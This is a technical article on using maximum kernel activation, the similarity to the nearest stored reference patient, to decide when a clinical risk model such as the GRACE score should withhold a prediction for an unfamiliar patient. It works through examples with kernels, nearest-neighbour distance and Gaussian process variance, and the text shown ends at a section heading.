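# Maximum kernel activation as a test of whether a clinical risk model should score a patient

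## Clinical risk scores and patients unlike those they were built on

Maximum kernel activation measures how closely a new case resembles the most similar case in a stored reference set. It can serve as a check on whether a clinical risk model should score a patient. If the patient resembles at least one reference patient closely enough, the model returns a risk. Otherwise it returns nothing, and a clinician assesses the patient some other way. Most risk models have no such check and produce a number for anyone whose values fit the input fields.

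A clinical risk model is a formula or trained model that turns a patient's variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, into the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days. One widely used example, the GRACE (Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events) score, estimates the risk of death in people who arrive at hospital with an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or unstable angina. *Predictors of hospital mortality in the global registry of acute coronary events* (2003) describes the first version, a logistic regression fitted to 11,389 patients, of whom 509 died in hospital. It uses eight variables: age, heart rate, systolic blood pressure, creatinine (a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail), Killip class (a four-step grade of heart failure), cardiac arrest at presentation, raised cardiac enzymes, and a shift in the ST segment of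 the electrocardiogram. Each extra ten years of age multiplies the odds of death by 1.7, and a cardiac arrest multiplies them by 4.3.

At the bedside, the regression becomes a sum of points, and the total maps to a probability. *Machine learning models’ assessment* reproduces a six-month points table in which a 67-year-old with a heart rate of 85, a systolic pressure of 130, a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dl, no heart failure, raised enzymes and an ST shift scores 152 points: 55 for age, 7 for heart rate, 37 for blood pressure, 8 for creatinine, 15 for the enzymes and 30 for the ST shift. For the 2003 version, *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* gives probabilities of death in hospital from 0.2% or less for the lowest scores to 52% or more for the highest.

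GRACE ranks patients well on average. Its c statistic, the chance that a random patient who died had a higher score than a random survivor, was 0.83 in the original data and 0.79 in a separate trial. Current guidelines use the score to guide treatment. *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome* (2025) reports a c statistic of 0.90 for in-hospital death when the newest version, GRACE 3.0, was tested on patients from countries outside its development data. These figures are averages over large groups, and Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* that a clinician cannot tell from a good average whether to trust the score for a particular patient.

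### Patients outside the training population

A risk model's training population is the set of patients whose records were used to fit it. For the 2003 GRACE model, these were adults who entered the registry between April 1999 and March 2001, excluding those who died within 24 hours of admission, so some of the sickest arrivals are missing. The six-month version drew on 94 hospitals in 14 countries, which were in Europe, the Americas, Australia and New Zealand according to *Prediction of risk of death and myocardial infarction in the six months* (2006). *Risk Prediction Models for Ischemic Cardiovascular Outcomes* notes that the early database included few Asian patients. Myers and colleagues analysed 43,063 registry patients for death within six months. About a third were women, and four in five were between 44 and 86 years old.

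A patient is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if they do not come from the distribution that produced the training population, and familiar, or in-distribution, if they do. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) describes several ways unfamiliar patients reach a model. The clearest is a new disease. No model that predates COVID-19 had training patients with that combination of symptoms. A hospital may also change its protocol and start admitting different people, or clinicians may use a model on a different age group or at a different hospital from the one it was fitted to.

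Someone may also record a value wrongly. Laboratories report creatinine in two units, and 1.1 mg/dl equals 97 micromoles per litre. Suppose a nurse enters 97 in the mg/dl field for the 67-year-old above. The top band of the points table is open-ended, so this absurd value adds 31 points instead of 8 and raises the total from 152 to 175, which doesn't look unusual.

Researchers call unfamiliar patients near-OOD (out-of-distribution) if they differ slightly from the training population and far-OOD if they differ greatly, but the labels depend on how the experimenter assembles the test. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) uses two American databases of intensive care records. For near-OOD, it splits one database on a single characteristic, for example by training on patients older than 70 and treating everyone younger as unfamiliar. For far-OOD, it uses the whole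 of the other database. It also creates artificial cases by multiplying one variable by 10, 100 or 1,000, which moves a patient step by step from near to far. The distinction between near and far is rough, because a second hospital with the same equipment and a similar catchment might supply patients much closer to the training population than a different age group would.

Whether a patient is unfamiliar depends on where they come from, so an unfamiliar patient from a new hospital can have exactly the same values as someone in the training data. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted elective admissions in one intensive care database, those patients appeared scattered among the rest, although many of their variables differed on average. No measure of similarity will identify such patients individually.

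A risk score can still perform well on patients unlike those it was built on. *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction* reports that GRACE reached a c statistic of 0.90 in a Thai registry and 0.93 in a Chinese cohort, even though GRACE's early data included few Asian patients. The same review reports 0.75 for heart attack patients with end-stage kidney disease. A model may do well or badly outside its training population, and its performance within that population gives little indication of which to expect.

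### Why the risk itself gives no warning

One might hope that a model would give itself away on such patients by returning a hesitant or peculiar risk. A logistic model with two variables is enough to show that it need not. Let the variables be age and the logarithm of creatinine, both standardised, so that 0 is the training average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model first computes a weighted sum, the logit:

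logit = −2 + 0.8 · age + 0.6 · creatinine

It then converts the logit to a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). To put the variables in everyday units, suppose the training patients had an average age of 60 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and a typical creatinine of 1.0 mg/dl with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the natural-log scale.

| Patient | Standardised values | Logit | Risk | Distance from the average patient |
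|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, creatinine 1.0 mg/dl | (0, 0) | −2.0 | 12% | 0 |
| Aged 100, creatinine 3.3 mg/dl | (4, 3) | 3.0 | 95% | 5 |
| Aged 90, creatinine 0.2 mg/dl | (3, −4) | −2.0 | 12% | 5 |

The formula gives the centenarian a logit of −2 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 3.0 and a risk of 95%. It would give the same risk whether the training data held a thousand similar patients or none within three standard deviations. It extends a straight line fitted to ordinary patients into a region where nobody has checked that the line still fits.

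A patient far from the average can still receive an ordinary prediction, so extreme predictions such as 95% are not a reliable warning that a patient is unusual. The 90-year-old with a creatinine of 0.2, which might reflect severe muscle wasting or a typing mistake, is just as far from the average as the centenarian, but the high age and low creatinine cancel and the model returns the average patient's 12%. The logit changes in one direction across the plane of age and creatinine and stays constant at right angles to it, so patients any distance apart along that second direction get the same predicted risk.

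Ordinary linear regression offers a partial remedy, because the interval around a prediction widens with the squared distance between the new case and the training average. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) give the formula in *Second opinion needed*, but note that its assumptions break down for more complicated models and that it does not extend easily to classification. Even where the interval is available, it relies on the relationship being linear.

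More flexible models have the same problem. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large family of them, neural networks built from ReLUs, which are units that pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is a linear function inside each. If all the values for almost any patient are multiplied by a growing factor, the patient eventually enters a region and never leaves it. As the factor keeps growing, the network's scores for "dies" and "survives" move apart without limit, and its confidence in one of them approaches 100%. The proof requires only that the two outcomes do not have identical weights in that region.

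Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, showed that pushing one variable to an extreme makes the prediction settle at a fixed value. They also covered methods that combine many networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. If no weight in the outermost region is exactly zero, four common uncertainty measures also settle at fixed levels, so beyond a certain point a value a thousand times too large gets no higher an uncertainty score than one a hundred times too large. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Kompa and colleagues, who cite a benchmark in support of combining networks on out-of-distribution data. On intensive care records, Ulmer and colleagues found that most of the networks they tried, including combined ones, became more confident as they corrupted a variable more heavily. The theorems describe the limit for continuous variables, so they fit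 a mistyped creatinine better than a patient who is ten years older than the training population.

### Abstention and its two grounds

If a risk score cannot show when it is unreliable, a separate check has to determine when to withhold it. Abstention means withholding the score and assessing the patient another way. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides a model that can abstain into two parts, a predictor that computes the output and a rejector that determines whether to release it.

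Kompa and colleagues argue that a medical model should be able to abstain by outputting "I don't know", much as a physician asks a colleague about an unusual case, so that staff can look again or order more tests. Their example is a model that locates organs on a scan and is given a scan of a patient whose organs are mirrored left to right. They found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining. They would allow the clinician to see the model's output alongside the alert, which is milder than withholding it.

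A model can abstain because of ambiguity or distance. Ambiguity means that the outcome is uncertain among similar patients. For example, the training data may hold many people like this one, about half of whom died. The cause may be chance, or a missing variable that would have separated the survivors from the dead. Hendrickx and colleagues also count cases where the model is too simple for the true pattern. More records of the same kind would not fix any of these problems. Distance, which much of the literature calls novelty, means that the training data hold no similar patients. *A3SOM, abstained explainable semi-supervised neural network based on self-organizing map* (Creux, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer subtype that nobody has yet described. More records would help here if they came from patients like the one being scored.

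Ambiguity is the older concern, and the predicted risk is a reasonable guide to it. In a common version of the rule, a correct prediction carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and an abstention carries a penalty of α, somewhere in between. The expected penalty for predicting is then the chance of being wrong, so the model should abstain whenever that chance exceeds α. With α at 0.2, the model would score both patients in the table above, because it predicts death for the centenarian with a 5% chance of error and survival for the 90-year-old with a 12% chance of error. But the rule relies on the model's own probabilities, which nobody has tested in that part of the plane.

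A rule can be called a "distance" rule without measuring how much a patient differs from those the model was built on. Creux and colleagues describe one for neural networks that abstains when the highest predicted probability falls below a threshold, and the centenarian's 95% would easily pass it. A safer test compares the patient's variables with those of stored patients and ignores the predicted risk.

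Maximum kernel activation makes that comparison with a similarity function that equals 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as they differ more. It measures only distance, so a patient with hundreds of near-identical reference patients gets a value close to 1 even if half of those patients died. This limitation matters less for a risk model than for a classifier that must answer yes or no, because "50%" is an accurate and usable answer for a group whose outcomes split evenly.

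### Measuring how well a detector works

A rule that abstains on unfamiliar patients can fail by scoring some of them or by rejecting familiar ones. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar patients on whom the model abstains, and the false rejection rate is the share of familiar patients on whom it abstains. When unfamiliar patients are rare, most abstentions can be on familiar patients even if the false rejection rate is low. For example, if a hospital sees 1,000 familiar and 50 unfamiliar patients, and the model abstains on 50 of the familiar and 40 of the unfamiliar, the detection rate is 80% and the false rejection rate is 5%, but 50 of the 90 abstentions are on patients the model could have scored.

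Both rates depend on the threshold. A stricter one catches more unfamiliar patients but also turns away more familiar ones. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar case as less familiar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order, as Ulmer and colleagues saw when networks grew more confident on corrupted records.

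Papers on this subject often report one AUROC for separating patients who died from survivors, which is the risk score's c statistic, and another for separating unfamiliar patients from familiar ones. In *Trust Issues*, most of the networks that predicted death with an AUROC near 0.85 did little better than chance at recognising patient groups missing from their training data.

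## How the maximum kernel activation is computed

The calculation takes four steps. A program standardises the new patient's variables, measures the distance from the patient to every reference patient, converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1 with a kernel, and keeps the largest similarity. For reference patients r₁ to rₙ and a kernel k, the maximum kernel activation of a patient x is

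s(x) = max { k(x, r₁), k(x, r₂), …, k(x, rₙ) }

The word "activation" comes from a type of neural network in which each unit stores a point and responds more strongly to inputs closer to that point. In *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, an MIT patent from the 1990s, Kramer, Leonard and Ungar treated a small maximum response among these units as a warning that the network is extrapolating.

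### From clinical values to one number

To standardise a variable, the program subtracts the training average and divides by the training standard deviation. Otherwise, similarity would depend on the choice of units. With age in years and creatinine in mg/dl, two patients who differ only by three years of age are 3 apart, while two patients of the same age with creatinine values of 1.0 and 3.5 are 2.5 apart. The creatinine difference matters more, because the higher value points to badly failing kidneys. On the standardised scales of the earlier logistic example, the distances become 0.3 and 3.1.

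The averages and standard deviations must come from the training population, not the hospital using the model. If a geriatric hospital standardised ages using its own average of 85, an 85-year-old there would get a value of 0, the same as a typical 60-year-old in the training data, and the check would miss the age difference.

The distance d is usually Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences across all variables. The most common kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−d²/2σ²), where the kernel width σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Choosing σ is a separate problem, and the example here uses σ = 1. It has three reference patients, at (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1), and two new ones. Patient A, at (0.5, 0.2), is a 65-year-old with a creatinine of about 1.1 mg/dl. Patient B, at (4, 3), is the centenarian whose risk the logistic model put at 95%.

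| Reference patient | Everyday values | d² from A | Kernel value for A | d² from B | Kernel value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Aged 60, creatinine 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.865 | 25.00 | 0.000004 |
| (1, 0.5) | Aged 70, creatinine 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.844 | 15.25 | 0.0005 |
| (−1, 1) | Aged 50, creatinine 1.5 | 2.89 | 0.236 | 29.00 | 0.0000005 |

The largest value in each column is s, which is 0.865 for A and about 0.0005 for B. The 90-year-old with a creatinine of 0.2, whose predicted risk looked ordinary, has an s of about 0.000005, even lower than the centenarian's.

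The measure also falls sharply with the unit mistake that barely changed the GRACE total. With the correct creatinine of 1.1 mg/dl, the 67-year-old in that example has s = 0.92. If a nurse types 97 instead, the standardised creatinine rises from 0.2 to 11.4 and s falls to about 5 × 10⁻²⁵.

Kramer and colleagues explain where simpler tests of whether a patient falls outside the training data fail. Separate limits on each variable miss odd combinations. If the training data include someone aged 90 and someone else with a creatinine of 0.2, a patient with both values passes. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the training average after allowing for correlations, can detect such combinations but works badly when the training population forms separate clusters. If a model's training patients came from a children's ward and a geriatric ward, a 45-year-old might be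 close to the average but unlike any of them. The convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training points, would also contain the 45-year-old. Comparing the patient with individual reference patients avoids these errors, provided that the reference patients cover the training population well.

### The Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels

Many functions can serve as the kernel. Three common choices are:

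- Gaussian: k = exp(−d²/2σ²)
- Laplace: k = exp(−d/σ)
- Cauchy: k = 1/(1 + d²/σ²)

With σ = 1, they give these values:

| Distance | Gaussian | Laplace | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0.007 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.00005 | 0.010 |

The Gaussian and Cauchy kernels are nearly flat close to a reference patient, so a small laboratory error hardly changes the result. The Laplace kernel, however, loses almost a tenth of its value within the first tenth of a standard deviation.

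The kernels differ much more at larger distances. Doubling the distance raises the Gaussian value to the fourth power and squares the Laplace value, but reduces the Cauchy value only to about a quarter. The centenarian therefore has s ≈ 0.0005 under the Gaussian kernel, 0.02 under the Laplace and 0.06 under the Cauchy. A clinician could easily read 0.06 as weak resemblance and 0.0005 as none, although the patient and the reference patients are the same.

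Because the Gaussian tail is thin, the kernel value rounds to exactly zero beyond about 14 kernel widths in single-precision arithmetic, which many neural network programs use. All patients past that point then tie. This does not affect a decision to abstain, but it removes information about how severe a typing error is. Storing the squared distance or the logarithm of the kernel value preserves that information.

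### Why the kernel must be bounded

Many models compare two patients with a dot product, which multiplies their values variable by variable and adds the results. The dot product is a poor test of familiarity because it can grow as a patient becomes more extreme. Patient A's dot product with the reference patient at (1, 0.5) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the centenarian's is 4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5. The reference patient's dot product with itself is only 1.25, so by this measure the centenarian is more than four times as similar to the reference patient as that patient is to itself. Moving the centenarian twice as far out, to (8, 6), doubles the dot product to 11. A rule that abstained on low values would allow the model to score such patients, and more extreme patients would clear the threshold by a wider margin.

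Kramer and colleagues describe the difference between dot-product units and distance kernels geometrically. The inputs that produce a given response from a dot-product unit lie on an infinite flat surface. For a distance kernel, they lie on a sphere around the stored point, so only inputs near that point produce a strong response.

The kernel must reach its maximum only for identical patients and must fall as the distance between patients grows. Cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, never exceeds 1, but it doesn't meet these requirements because it compares only directions. For example, it equals 1 for the 70-year-old at (1, 0.5) and the patient at (4, 2), a 100-year-old with a creatinine of 2.2.

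Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, used small two-dimensional datasets to compare a Gaussian kernel with the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, which builds on dot products. The model's uncertainty was low around the training points and high elsewhere with the Gaussian kernel, but followed the data much less closely with the ReLU kernel. Henning et al. could not relate the ReLU kernel's values to any distance between inputs.

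### The same ranking as nearest-neighbour distance

If all reference patients share one kernel width and one way of measuring distance, the maximum kernel activation ranks patients exactly as the distance to the nearest reference patient does. The proof is short. Each of the three kernels has the form g(d/σ), where g falls strictly as d/σ rises. The largest kernel value therefore comes from the smallest distance:

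s(x) = max g(dᵢ/σ) = g(min dᵢ/σ)

Here dᵢ is the distance from x to reference patient i. Because g is strictly decreasing, one patient has a higher s than another exactly when their nearest reference patient is closer. The smallest distance is √0.29 = 0.54 for patient A, √15.25 = 3.9 for the centenarian, and √24.25 = 4.9 for the 90-year-old. With all three kernels, s is therefore highest for patient A and lowest for the 90-year-old.

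The AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, so s(x) and nearest-neighbour distance give the same AUROC on any dataset, whatever the kernel or σ. A threshold on s is equivalent to a maximum distance to the nearest reference patient. For the Gaussian kernel, s(x) ≥ τ means that at least one reference patient lies within σ√(−2 ln τ). With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, this radius is 1.18, compared with 1.00 for the Cauchy kernel and 0.69 for the Laplace. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 2 and a threshold of about 0.84 rejects the same patients as one with a width of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

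The kernel adds a fixed scale, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for an exact match, which is easier to read than a distance whose typical size depends on the number of variables. Treating the value as a probability needs separate support, such as training that ties it to how often the model is right. In the worked example, doubling σ raises the centenarian's value from 0.0005 to 0.15 without any new information about the patient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability reading for a version that compares an image with the average position of each class, the formula behind deterministic uncertainty quantification. It describes the result as the probability that the case is not out-of-distribution.

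Because of this equivalence, tests of nearest-neighbour detectors are also evidence about the maximum kernel activation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) ranks images by their distance to the k-th nearest training image, where the user chooses k. The method assumes no particular shape for the training distribution, and search software can find the neighbours within milliseconds even among billions of stored images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same distance and flags a case when it is larger than the distance for nearly all the reference cases.

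With k = 1, the ranking matches that of s(x) computed on the same features. Larger values of k correspond to the k-th largest kernel value, so results for them apply less directly to s(x). Both methods rescale each case's features to unit length before measuring distance. That may suit the internal features of an image network, but on raw clinical variables it would discard the length of the feature vector, as cosine similarity does, and make the patients at (4, 2) and (1, 0.5) identical.

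The equivalence fails when reference patients have different widths. The measure then divides the distance to each reference patient by that reference patient's width, and ranks new patients by the smallest result. For example, suppose there is one standardised variable, with one reference patient at 0 (width 0.5) and another at 4 (width 2). A new patient at −1 is 1 away from the first and scores exp(−2) = 0.14. A new patient at 6 is 2 away from the second and scores exp(−0.5) = 0.61. The patient at 6 scores higher despite being further from the nearest reference patient.

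Unequal widths are common in networks built from such units. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) gives each centre its own width, based on how far its data points lie from it. Kramer and colleagues base each unit's width on the distances to neighbouring centres. Unequal widths can make sense clinically, since a tight cluster of routine admissions may need a smaller radius than a scattered group of complex ones. But the choice of widths then affects the ranking and needs testing.

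Using the Mahalanobis distance with one covariance matrix for everyone preserves the equivalence with nearest-neighbour distance, as long as "nearest" is also measured by the Mahalanobis distance. Mucsányi and colleagues also describe a version with a separate covariance matrix for each class, where a gap of two standard deviations in age could count for more near one class than near another. No single nearest-neighbour distance reproduces that ranking. Software can introduce a smaller discrepancy, because some programs compute the Laplace kernel from the sum of absolute differences instead of the Euclidean distance, which can change who is nearest.

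### The maximum compared with the average

The maximum kernel activation depends on only one reference patient. The natural alternative is the average kernel value over all n reference patients. Fechner, Jahn and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models*, point out that this average is a kernel density estimate, a standard way of estimating how common cases like x are in the training data. For the Gaussian kernel, the average and the density estimate differ only by a constant factor.

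The average is at most s, because no term exceeds s, and at least s/n, because one term equals s and the others are not negative. In the worked example, patient A's three kernel values average 0.65, well above the lower limit of 0.29, because two reference patients are close to A. The centenarian's average is 0.00016, almost exactly s/3, because only one of the three reference patients contributes noticeably.

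With many reference patients, the maximum and the average can differ greatly. Suppose a new patient is identical to one of 10,000 reference patients and far from all the others. Then s = 1, the highest possible value, but the average is about 0.0001. Suppose a second new patient lies 1.5 kernel widths from a dense group that contains all the other reference patients. For that patient, s and the average are both about 0.32. The first patient is more familiar as measured by the maximum, even though the second patient's average is more than 3,000 times higher.

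Which ranking is better depends on whether the single match is a genuine case or an error. If the reference patient belongs to a small but genuine group, such as young adults with a rare heart condition, the maximum correctly indicates that the training data included such a case, although the model may have learned very little from one example. If the match is an error, the maximum can be badly wrong. A training record with a creatinine mistyped as 97 mg/dl becomes a reference patient like any other, and the next patient of similar age with the same typing error gets a value near 1. The average would stay near zero. The second-largest kernel value would too, which is one reason to use k above 1 in nearest-neighbour methods.

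Kramer and colleagues considered the maximum "not an ideal measure" because it shows that training data exist nearby but not how much. They preferred a local density estimate built from the same units and compared the two on a simulated chemical reactor. After 15 minutes of normal running, the temperature of the incoming material began to drift upwards, and after about 22 minutes the network's predictions were no longer accurate. The density estimate crossed its limit at about that point. The maximum activation stayed near its limit of 0.5 and fell clearly below it only after 30 minutes. The comparison was unequal, however, because the density limit was the lowest value found in the training data, while 0.5 was a round number. A stricter limit for the maximum activation might have given an earlier warning.

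The choice between the maximum and the average matters much less for patients far from all the data. The average lies between s/n and s, so both measures rank two patients in the same order whenever the patients' values of s differ by a factor of more than n. With the Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 and 10,000 reference patients, both measures will rank anyone whose nearest neighbour is more than 4.4 away as less familiar than anyone whose nearest neighbour is within 1. The measures can disagree only when the values of s differ by a factor of n or less, which includes most of the near-OOD cases that are already hard to detect.

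*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, by Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, works with images and text. It replaces the sum over the whole training set with a sum over a few nearest neighbours, because the kernel falls so fast that the remaining terms are close to zero. The paper's measure of missing knowledge grows when there are few similar cases, and grows further when the outcomes of those cases are mixed, because a risk near 50% takes more records to estimate precisely than a risk near 1%. Without division by n, the kernel sum is a rough count of similar patients, which is close to the idea of effective sample size.

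The average has been useful in chemistry. Fechner and colleagues scored molecules by plain and weighted averages of kernel similarity, and by a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data. Leaving out the lowest-scoring half of the molecules considerably improved a model's ability to pick out active compounds. A drug company can ignore half of a large database, but this result provides little evidence of how such a score would perform at a false rejection rate acceptable in a hospital, which cannot turn away half of its patients.

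Even when all reference patients share the same kernel and width, the average is sensitive to that choice, unlike the maximum. With a broad kernel, or a heavy-tailed one such as the Cauchy, thousands of distant patients can outweigh one close match.

### Gaussian process variance

A Gaussian process is a regression method that gives a variance with each prediction. It treats the unknown true values for any group of patients as jointly normal, with the kernel as their covariance. Before it has any data, the variance for patient x is k(x, x), which is 1 for the three kernels above. Observations on similar patients reduce this to the posterior variance. The maximum kernel activation sets an upper limit on the posterior variance.

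To derive the limit, start with one reference patient r and an observed value y, which equals the true value for r plus noise of variance ν. All values have an average of zero before any observation. Predict the value for x by multiplying y by a weight w. Writing k for k(x, r), the expected squared error is

1 − 2wk + w²(1 + ν)

This is smallest when w = k/(1 + ν), and the error is then 1 − k²/(1 + ν). With more reference patients, the posterior variance is the smallest expected squared error that any weighted sum of their observations can achieve. More data can't increase it, because a weight of zero removes any observation that does not help. The one-patient result is therefore an upper limit whichever reference patient it uses, and the most similar one gives the tightest:

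posterior variance ≤ 1 − s(x)²/(1 + ν)

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, give the same inequality in terms of the nearest training point and credit the idea to earlier work. For patient A and a noise variance of 0.1, the upper limit on the posterior variance is 1 − 0.748/1.1 = 0.32. The exact posterior variance with all three reference patients is 0.11, because the second close neighbour is almost as informative as the first. For the centenarian, both figures are 1 to six decimal places, so the data give the model practically no information about such a patient.

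A high s thus guarantees a fairly low variance, but the variance can also be low when s is low, because many moderately similar patients can jointly provide a good deal of information. Noise limits how much n observations can contribute, so the posterior variance is at least 1 − n·s(x)²/ν. With 10,000 reference patients, a noise variance of 0.1 and the centenarian's s of 0.0005, the variance is still at least 0.97, so the maximum kernel activation and the Gaussian process agree for patients this far away.

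They differ where data are plentiful. Lederer and colleagues show that if m training points have a kernel value of at least κ with x, the upper limit becomes 1 − κ²/(1 + ν/m). With ν = 0.1, one exact match lowers the limit to 0.09 and ten lower it to 0.01, while the maximum kernel activation is 1 in both cases.

The noise variance determines whether the posterior variance behaves more like the maximum or more like the average. When the noise is small, the posterior variance drops almost to zero at each stored point, so a single match is enough. When the noise is large, individual points matter little and the posterior variance follows the overall density. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (Meyer and Xu, 2026) applies a score closely related to the posterior variance to the errors of regression models.

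The formula for the posterior variance does not include the outcomes, so the variance, like s(x), measures distance and not ambiguity. The derivation is exact only for regression with normally distributed noise, so a model of death or survival needs an approximation. A small variance implies a small error only if the true relationship is as smooth as the kernel assumes. If the risk of death jumps at a particular potassium level, a reference patient just on the other side of the jump will produce an s near 1 and a low variance, but the prediction may still be wrong. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, prove that a bound on the prediction error shrinks as a kernel-based measure of data density grows, but they assume that the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process.

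The maximum takes much less computation than an exact Gaussian process. With 10,000 reference patients, it requires 10,000 distances per new patient. The Gaussian process must first factorise a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, which takes on the order of a trillion operations, and then needs about 100 million more for each new patient. Fechner and colleagues rejected Gaussian processes partly because of this computation, but they overstated it by assuming that every prediction needs a new matrix inversion, when one factorisation can be reused for all later patients.

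## Risk models built from kernel units

Some risk models compute kernel values between a new patient and stored points on the way to the risk. The largest of these values is s(x), so such a model supplies the measure at almost no extra cost. The models share one formula for the logit:

logit = b + w₁·k(x, c₁) + w₂·k(x, c₂) + … + wₘ·k(x, cₘ)

The points c₁ to cₘ are the reference patients. Each weight w raises or lowers the predicted risk of patients who resemble its point, and b is a constant. The models differ in which points they store and how they set the weights.

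A radial basis function (RBF) network stores cluster centres. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* describes the traditional way to train one, in which clustering sets the centres and widths, and a linear or logistic regression then finds the weights.

Kernel logistic regression stores every training patient and assigns each one a weight. It fits the weights to the outcomes, with a penalty on complicated solutions. In the fitted model, a patient's weight is proportional to the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted risk. A patient who died with a predicted risk of 95% gets a small positive weight, and one who died with a predicted risk of 5% gets a weight 19 times as large.

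A support vector machine outputs a score, which a small logistic regression usually converts into a probability. The model stores only its support vectors, the training patients who lie near the boundary between the two outcomes or on the wrong side of it. A typical survivor can have many close matches in the training data and still be far from every support vector, so a low s(x) does not reliably show that a patient is unfamiliar. An abstention rule for a support vector machine should compare patients with a broader sample of the training data.

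### The return to a default risk

The formula limits how far the logit can move from b. Ignoring the signs of the weights removes any cancellation between them, so it can only increase the total. Replacing every kernel value by the largest one, s(x), can only increase it further:

|logit − b| ≤ |w₁|·k(x, c₁) + … + |wₘ|·k(x, cₘ) ≤ s(x)·(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|)

The logit differs from b by at most s(x)·Σ|wⱼ|, so as s(x) approaches zero, the logit approaches b and the risk approaches 1/(1 + e^(−b)), the model's default risk. A change in the logit changes the risk by at most a quarter as much, so the risk lies within s(x)·Σ|wⱼ|/4 of the default.

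The three reference patients from the earlier example, at (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1), now have weights of −1, 1.5 and 0.5. With b = −2, the default risk is about 12%. The table compares this kernel model with the plain logistic model from the first section.

| Patient | s(x) | Risk from the logistic model | Risk from the kernel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, aged 65, creatinine 1.1 mg/dl | 0.865 | 19% | 19% |
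| Aged 100, creatinine 3.3 mg/dl | 0.0005 | 95% | 12% |
| Aged 90, creatinine 0.2 mg/dl | 0.000005 | 12% | 12% |
| Aged 67, creatinine 1.1 mg/dl mistyped as 97 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ | over 99% | 12% |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 3, so the centenarian's logit must lie within 0.0015 of −2. The two models' predictions agree for patient A but differ greatly for the centenarian, for whom neither model has relevant data.

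The kernel model avoids extreme extrapolation, but its answer can be more misleading. A clinician would probably recheck the laboratory values after seeing a risk above 99% for a fairly well 67-year-old, but not after seeing the kernel model's 12%. With the correct creatinine, the kernel model gives this patient 22%, so the typing error nearly halves the predicted risk without leaving a visible sign.

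A predicted risk near the default of about 12% does not show that a patient is unfamiliar, because many familiar patients actually have that risk. The model therefore needs an explicit rule that withholds the score when s(x) falls below a threshold.

The default risk has little clinical meaning. It applies where no unit responds because there are no training patients nearby, so the data determine b only indirectly. Every unfamiliar patient would get a risk of 4.5% if b happened to match the death rate in the first GRACE data, or 50% if the modeller left b out. A cardiologist would read 50% as a very high risk of death, although in a classifier with two outcomes it may look like an admission of ignorance.

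The bound is also less useful when the weights are large. Suppose a kernel logistic regression has 10,000 reference patients and weights with an average absolute value of 0.2, so Σ|wⱼ| is 2,000. The bound then guarantees a logit within 0.1 of b only if s(x) is at most 0.00005. With a Gaussian kernel, the patient must be at least 4.5 kernel widths from every reference patient, and with a Cauchy kernel, at least 141. In practice the logit usually gets close to b at shorter distances, because positive and negative weights partly cancel. But patients at moderate distances can get a risk that is neither well supported nor close to the default, and only s(x) distinguishes them from familiar patients.

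The bound does not hold for RBF networks that divide each kernel value by the sum of all the kernel values. The centenarian's three kernel values are all tiny, but the one for the 70-year-old reference patient at (1, 0.5) makes up 99% of their sum. After the division, the model scores the centenarian almost exactly as it would that 70-year-old, giving a risk of 37%. The maximum kernel activation still works as a check if the program computes it before the division.

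### Deterministic uncertainty quantification

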